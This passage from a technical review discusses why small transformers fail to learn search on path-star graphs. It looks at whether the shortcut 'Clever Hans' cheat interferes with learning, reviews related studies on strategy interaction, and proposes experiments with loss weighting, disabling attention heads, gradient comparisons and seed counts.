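The researchers then multiplied the loss on the first prediction by 40. The models skipped the shortcut phase, and their accuracy at every position fitted the original formula, although they learned the later terms more slowly. The data therefore contained enough signal to teach the formula, so the symptom view is wrong for this task. The training signal from the easy positions seems to have outweighed the signal from the hard one.

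Training path-star models on the first step alone takes this remedy further by giving every other token a weight of zero. Those models still fail, so the problem isn't simply that the easy tokens outweigh the first step in the loss.

### When one strategy helps another

Learning an early strategy can also build parts that a later one needs. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to label a character after seeing two labelled ones. One of those two always belonged to the same class as the third, so a model could match the characters and copy the label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so a model could instead recall the right label and find it in the prompt. The models learned to match first, then gradually switched to recall.

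Both strategies used the same second layer, while the first layer changed its role. To test whether this sharing helped, the researchers trained fresh models on data where only matching worked. The models stalled, but they learned matching quickly when given a frozen second layer and output weights from a model that had ended training using recall.

That donor had once used matching, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with donors trained only on recall. Only donors that had seen about 10 to 32 million sequences helped. Those trained for longer may have failed because they had become too specialised.

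Fully formed recall also prevented matching from appearing. The researchers moved recall-only models to the original data, where both strategies work. Models with little recall-only training learned matching for a while, but those with more never did. A fresh model does learn matching on this data, so this is the most direct sign of interference in any of these studies. However, recall already gives a low loss there, so gradient starvation could produce the same result without any lasting damage to the weights.

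Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shattered Compositionality* that transformers needed to learn an easy prediction in order to learn harder ones. The models added four numbers of up to three digits and wrote the sum backwards, starting with the units. They learned the thousands digit first, although they wrote it last. When the researchers removed only the thousands digit from the training loss, the models never learned the other three digits, and error rates on those digits stayed near the 90 percent expected from guessing.

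Zhao and colleagues explain this by noting that, without knowing the carries, a model can get information about a single digit of the sum only from the leading digits of the inputs. Once it has learned about the carry into the thousands place, the hundreds digits become informative, and so on for each lower place. In the same paper, they also found brief competition between skills, as models learning to compare two numbers temporarily got worse at comparing leading digits when they began to recognise equal numbers.

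### Could edge lookup be part of the search?

On a path-star graph, the forward lookup behind the cheat and the backward lookup needed for the search could share a first layer. Huang and colleagues describe a two-layer circuit in which the first layer copies each token to the position after it. In the edge 9→4, the second layer can then find the 4 and read the copied 9. Forward lookup could use the same copies, so that in the edge 3→9 the second layer would find the copied 3 and read the 9. The two lookups would differ only in which token the second layer finds and which it reads.

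If a model searched by tracing every arm of the graph forward, the cheat would be a single step of that search. A model that has learned only the cheat still can't take several steps before writing anything.

Learning the cheat might therefore help with the search, as recall helped with matching. The two-layer analysis by Huang and colleagues hints at this, since the easy token their theorem omits would have strengthened the copying that backward lookup needs. But a second layer that has specialised in forward lookup might be hard to adapt, like the later donors in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

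Training on the first step alone removes the cheat, but it also removes the practice at edge lookup. If that practice helps a model learn the search, the failure of first-step training is weaker evidence about what a model could learn once it can look up edges. Training on whole arms does teach edge lookup, and it fails too. So on shuffled path-star graphs, learning to look up an edge is not enough for a model to start learning the search.

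## Which experiments separate a harmful shortcut from a symptom?

Most of the results on graph search can be sorted by whether the Clever Hans cheat could predict the later nodes and whether training included subtask decomposition, meaning shorter searches that a model could learn before the full one.

| | No shorter searches | Shorter searches supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat available | Whole arms, shuffled edges: chance. Whole arms, ordered edges: mostly learned. Memorised graph: learned. | Random targets, mixed lengths, ranking, two- or three-token prediction: learned on small graphs, often unreliable on larger ones. |
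| Cheat removed or weakened | First step alone: chance. Matching the two ends of each arm: 4 of 80 runs. Memorised graph, first step alone: learned. | Teacherless training: 5 of 18 combinations. Masking and split trees: learned on small graphs. Naming only the next node on varied graphs: learned, less often as graphs grow. |

(The reversed target has no place in the table, because a single lookup is the intended solution there.)

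The cheat is not necessary for failure, since models trained on the first step alone fail without it. It is not sufficient either, since models trained with random targets often succeed while it is available. The presence of shorter searches in training predicts success better than the cheat's absence does, but not perfectly. Models learned from ordered edge lists and from memorised graphs without shorter searches, and most teacherless models failed even though their training supplied them.

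The table does not refute absorption, because hiding the answer tokens changes both conditions at once. Frydenlund partly accepts absorption, attributing the failure of the original task to "obscuring or absorbing decomposition supervision", but does not think the cheat must be removed. Frydenlund does add that preventing all shortcuts may matter for generalization.

### Slower, or never as good

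A cheat could do harm that the table would not show, because each entry records only whether models passed some threshold within a fixed amount of training. Even with shorter searches available, the cheat might double the number of examples a model needs, or keep its accuracy below that of a model without the cheat. Comparing the two rows on the right does not reveal such harm, because their methods supply different searches.

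No published path-star experiment seems to have tested for this kind of harm directly. A test would need one measurement for delay and another for the final level. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, proposed a set of measurements that could serve, the Einstellung Rigidity Index. (The Einstellung effect is a psychologists' term for a familiar method blocking the discovery of a better one.) It compares a model that has already trained on something else with a fresh one:

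$$\text{delay} = E_{\text{pre}} - E_{\text{fresh}}, \qquad \text{deficit} = A_{\text{fresh}} - A_{\text{pre}}$$

Here E is the amount of training on the new task that a model needs to reach a chosen accuracy, and A is its final accuracy. Suppose that on a path-star task a fresh model reaches 95 percent after 20 million examples, and a model that already knows the shortcut needs 30 million. If both finish at 99 percent, the shortcut delayed the skill by 10 million examples. If the second model instead levels off at 80 percent, the shortcut limited its final accuracy.

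The third part of the index compares how much the two models rely on the shortcut. Gu and Shi measure how much each model's accuracy drops when the shortcut is removed, then take the difference between the two models. Their warning pattern occurs when a model learns early, ends no worse than the fresh one and relies more on the shortcut. That pattern suits shortcuts that inflate the score. The Clever Hans cheat cannot raise accuracy on the first step, so on a path-star graph the signs of harm would be a positive delay or deficit.

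Gu and Shi tried the index on images. They trained networks on eight broad classes, then on four new ones, two of which had a magenta square in the corner of every image. Under plain continued training, the pretrained networks scored 60.0 percent on the marked classes with the square visible and 69.5 percent with it covered. Fresh networks scored 62.8 and 60.8 percent. With the square visible, the pretrained networks had a deficit of 2.8 points relative to the fresh ones. The difference in reliance between the two was −11.5 points, because the square lowered the pretrained networks' accuracy and slightly raised that of the fresh networks.

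Gu and Shi conclude that this does not indicate Einstellung-like rigidity, but it is weak evidence either way. The square first appeared in the second phase, so no network had learned the shortcut beforehand. Both marked classes also had the same square, so the networks could not use it to tell them apart. Parts of the paper's text give the deficit the opposite sign from the results table. The measurements are still useful for path-star experiments.

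### What each view predicts

Most of the following designs start from a version of the task that models can learn even when the cheat is available, such as random targets on arms of five nodes. This leaves room for a fresh model to do better than one with the cheat, unlike in the original first-step-only experiments.

| Design | Interference | Absorption | Symptom view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the cheat, then train only the first step | slower than a fresh model, or capped | same as a fresh model | same as a fresh model |
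| Drop the later tokens from the loss | learns faster | same or slower | same |
| Use separate networks for the first step and the rest | learns faster than a joint network | same or slower | same |
| Reduce the weight of the later tokens by degrees | faster as the weight falls | same or slower | same |
| Compare gradients of easy and hard tokens | opposed | unrelated once the cheat is perfect | unrelated |
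| Disable edge lookup on the original task, keep all targets | no prediction by itself | starts to learn | stays at chance |

These predictions consider each view on its own. Edge lookup may be a building block of the search, as the shared circuits described earlier suggest. If so, a model that knows the cheat could even learn the first step faster.

### Teaching the cheat first

The most direct way to test for interference is to train a model on the cheat until it executes the cheat perfectly, then switch to data that teach the skill. Ordinary training on the original task produces a perfect cheat, but it also teaches the model to divide its probability evenly over the start node's neighbours. Leaving the first step out of the loss avoids that side effect. Bachmann and Nagarajan's random-neighbour test can confirm that the model has learned the cheat.

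In the second phase, this model and a fresh one would train on the same new graphs with random targets, with the loss computed only on the first step. Because the loss includes no later tokens, absorption cannot cause a difference between the two models, so any difference must come from the state of the network after the first phase.

That state might be poor for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Networks can lose plasticity after long training on almost anything, so the experiment needs a third group that spends the first phase on a task without edge lookup, such as copying the start and target. If that group is just as slow, the shortcut is not the cause. All groups also need the same learning rate and a newly initialised optimiser in the second phase.

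"Equal steps" could mean giving the fresh model as many steps as the second phase, which tests whether the cheat left the network in a worse state. It could also mean giving the fresh model as many steps as both phases combined, which tests whether the time spent on the cheat would have been better spent on the skill.

The closest result on a graph task comes from *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. Its models first memorised the edges of a single graph, including the forward lookups that make up the cheat. They then trained only on the first step and reached high accuracy on paths they had not seen. Knowing the lookups did not prevent the models from learning the skill, but the experiment cannot show whether it delayed them, because a fresh model would know nothing about the graph and so would not be a fair comparison. The learning rate also peaked at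 0.01 in the first phase and 0.00005 in the second, which suits the paper's purpose but would make learning speeds hard to interpret.

Singh and colleagues came closer to the full design with their recall-only models, but recall already gave those models a low loss. A path-star version would avoid this ambiguity because even a model that uses the cheat perfectly would still have the full loss on the first step.

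### Dropping the later tokens, or moving them to another network

The comparison with random targets proposed earlier fits this design. In it, some models are trained on whole arms and others on the first step alone. If the first-step group learned more slowly, the later tokens would seem to help.

Ordered edge lists would be an even cleaner setting because models learn from them without any shorter searches, so there would be no need to check which exercises each group received. If dropping the later tokens also sped up learning on ordered lists, the harm could not depend on shorter searches.

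The loss needs some care. Many training programs average it over all the answer tokens. Removing three of four tokens then makes the remaining one count four times as much, which could speed up learning for a trivial reason. Keeping the first step's own weight fixed avoids this. (With Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, the problem is smaller but does not disappear early in training.)

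If the first step and the rest are learned by separate networks that share nothing, the first network is just a model trained on the first step alone. The design becomes informative when the networks share some of their layers, as in the paired image networks of Tsoy and Konstantinov. An experimenter could share only the lowest layer, then the lowest two, and so on. If learning slows once a particular layer is shared, the interference probably arises there.

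Singh and colleagues used a similar method to locate a change of strategy. They took networks from different points in training and replaced one layer of each with the same layer from another point. When the second layer came from the end of training, the networks behaved almost as before. When the researchers instead fixed the first layer at one point in training, behaviour stopped changing from then on, so the switch from matching to recall had happened in the first layer. On path-star graphs, an experimenter could combine the lower layers of a model that learned the cheat with fresh upper layers, or its upper layers with fresh lower layers, and train both hybrids on the skill.

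Separate networks also have more total capacity than a joint one. Frydenlund's joint network had only two attention heads per layer and represented each token with 64 numbers, so the two tasks might compete for capacity. Making the joint network wider would test this, because the gap should shrink if limited capacity is the problem.

### Varying the strength of the cheat

A dose experiment changes the strength of the shortcut by degrees. On path-star graphs, the obvious way to do this is to vary the share of answer tokens that are hidden. Frydenlund's masking experiments show that hiding tokens can work, but the share hidden also determines how many shorter searches the model is given.

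Suppose training hides each earlier token independently with probability p, and an arm has five nodes. The cheat can predict a later node whenever the node before it is visible, which has probability 1 − p. If the first step is hidden, which has probability p, predicting the node after it requires a backward search of two lookups. Predicting the node after that requires a search of one lookup only if both nodes before it are hidden, which has probability p².

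| Tokens hidden | Cheat works | Search of two lookups | Search of one lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 81% |

Frydenlund trained on batches of 1,024 examples. Hiding 5 percent of the tokens would put about 51 two-lookup searches and about 3 one-lookup searches in each batch, while leaving the cheat almost intact. If models learned the skill at that rate, it would show that a cheat that works 95 percent of the time does not prevent learning it. Faster learning at 50 percent would show little, since each batch would also contain more searches of both kinds.

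To hold the searches constant, an experimenter could supply them through random targets, leave every answer token visible, and vary how much the later tokens count in the loss. The recurrence experiments described earlier did something similar by giving the hard prediction more weight. However, a model may perfect the cheat at any weight above zero if it trains for long enough. A low weight would then delay the cheat rather than weaken it, and the experiment would mostly show the effect of learning the cheat late.

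Qiu and colleagues had more control because they worked with strings of bits. They varied the strength and complexity of the shortcut and measured how long a network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the correct rule, repeating most settings 30 times. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the correct rule slowed learning.

Their experiments also varied something close to subtask decomposition. Besides parity, they used staircase functions, which reward partial solutions. With three bits, each worth +1 or −1, the label is the sign of

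$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

A network that looks only at the first bit is right on six of the eight possible inputs. Also using the second bit does not raise that score, but it lowers the loss by letting the network adjust its confidence. The first bit is always right when the second is +1, but only half the time when it is −1. By contrast, for the parity of three bits, no single bit or pair of bits predicts the answer better than chance.

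In the staircase task, networks learned the shortcut and the correct rule at the same time. Shortcuts slowed learning most clearly when the shortcut and the correct rule were both parities. This suggests that partial rewards reduce the harm without necessarily removing it. A path-star experiment would have to check whether the same is true there, because the two tasks are not close matches: Qiu and colleagues' shortcut competed with the correct rule to predict the same label, and the Clever Hans cheat does not.

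### Comparing gradients

Interference during training should be visible in the gradients. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on the first step and g₂ that of the loss on the later tokens, both for the weights they share. A small training step of size η on the later tokens changes the loss on the first step by about

$$-\eta\; g_1 \cdot g_2$$

Learning the cheat lowers the loss on the first step if the gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they are opposed. Chou and Hoang measured this alignment in their odd-or-even task using the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction).

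The angle is harder to interpret on path-star graphs. Once the cheat is perfect, g₂ is close to zero and its direction matters little, so the dot product, which takes size into account, is more informative. The gradients on the first step also largely cancel out across examples, so what remains in one batch may be noise. Comparing g₁ from two independent batches would show whether it is. If those two gradients are nearly at right angles to each other, their angles to g₂ mean little.

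Opposed gradients also don't always indicate harm. In Huang and colleagues' simplified two-layer model, the two gradients initially point in opposing directions, but the easy token's gradient is the one that points towards the solution. A gradient describes only the next small step, which can lead away from a circuit that would eventually solve the task. Gradient measurements are therefore best used to explain a delay already observed in another experiment.

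### Disabling edge lookup during training

Instead of hiding tokens, which changes the data, an experiment could remove the cheat by disabling the part of the network that performs it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) provides a method for this, a training framework that can hold chosen activations (the network's intermediate values) fixed throughout training. Earlier work had mostly intervened on finished networks or on saved copies from training. The researchers used the framework to isolate how the parts of an induction circuit form in a synthetic labelling task.

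On the original path-star task, an experimenter could let a model learn the cheat, find the attention heads that look up the edge leaving the previous node, and block that attention wherever the model predicts a node after the first step. The experimenter would leave the heads active where the model predicts the first step, in case the search needs them too. The prompts, answers and targets would stay the same, but the loss on the later tokens would rise again.

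This is about as close as an experiment can come to a model that lacks only the cheat. If the model then learned the first step, that would support absorption, because the data would contain no added exercises. If it stayed at chance, that would favour the symptom view. The same tool could test interference on a learnable version of the task. The experimenter would drop the later tokens from the loss, then check whether a model with the circuit disabled learns the first step faster than an untouched copy.

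The main difficulty is keeping the cheat disabled. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, every head in the second layer showed some induction-like behaviour, though one head developed it earliest and most strongly. If several heads can look up edges, the others may still do so after one is blocked. The previous node is also still visible in the input, so training rewards any new way of doing the same lookup. The experimenter would have to repeat the random-neighbour test throughout training and block each new way as it appeared.

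### Settings that can imitate an effect

With a fixed training set, a delay in learning the skill can look like a permanent limit. Once a model has memorised its training graphs, further training does little to teach it to search, and a model that has been through an earlier training phase might memorise them sooner than one trained from scratch. Generating new graphs for every group removes this problem.

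The number of possible labels also affects how often training examples repeat. With nine labels, two arms of five nodes allow only 725,760 combinations of graph and target. In 100 million examples, each combination would appear more than a hundred times, usually with the edges in a different order. With 100 labels, almost none would repeat. Results from the two settings are therefore not comparable, even if both use fresh graphs.

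Edge order can decide the outcome by itself, so every group needs edge lists ordered the same way. Training length also matters. Some of Frydenlund's runs were above chance but below 95 percent when training ended, and stopping there makes it impossible to tell whether a model is learning slowly or has reached its limit. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, networks trained with the strongest shortcuts eventually succeeded, but a shorter run would have recorded a failure.

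The choice of optimiser can also affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale its updates, using Qiu and colleagues' type of data with staircase functions. Networks trained with Adam learned the correct features better and relied less on the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues used SGD, so the delays they found may not carry over to transformers trained with Adam.

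### How many seeds?

Whether a path-star model learns often depends on its random seed, which determines its starting weights and the order of its data. When Frydenlund tried random targets in the original settings, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, or 15 percent. If each run has a 15 percent chance of success, the probability that n runs all fail is

$$0.85^{\,n}$$

| Runs | Probability that all fail |
|---|---|
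| 3 | 61% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 11 | 17% |
| 20 | 4% |

An experimenter who used five seeds would therefore miss the effect almost half the time. It takes 19 seeds to bring the risk below 5 percent. Looked at the other way, five failures out of five are compatible, at the usual 5 percent level, with a true success rate as high as 45 percent. (The calculation assumes the same chance for every run, although Frydenlund's 20 runs covered four numbers of arms.)

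The evidence for failure on the original task is stronger than this might suggest. All 40 of Frydenlund's runs on arms of five or seven nodes failed, which would happen about 0.15 percent of the time if each run had a 15 percent chance of success. But this calculation pools eight graph shapes with five seeds each, so a low success rate on one shape could still have gone unnoticed.

Detecting a delay by counting successes takes even more runs. With 20 seeds per group, a difference between 16 and 12 successes could easily be chance. Recording how many examples each run needs to reach the threshold is more informative, if the analysis includes the runs that never reach it. Gu and Shi leave the delay undefined for those runs. Averaging only the other runs would exclude the ones in which the shortcut might have kept the skill below the threshold.
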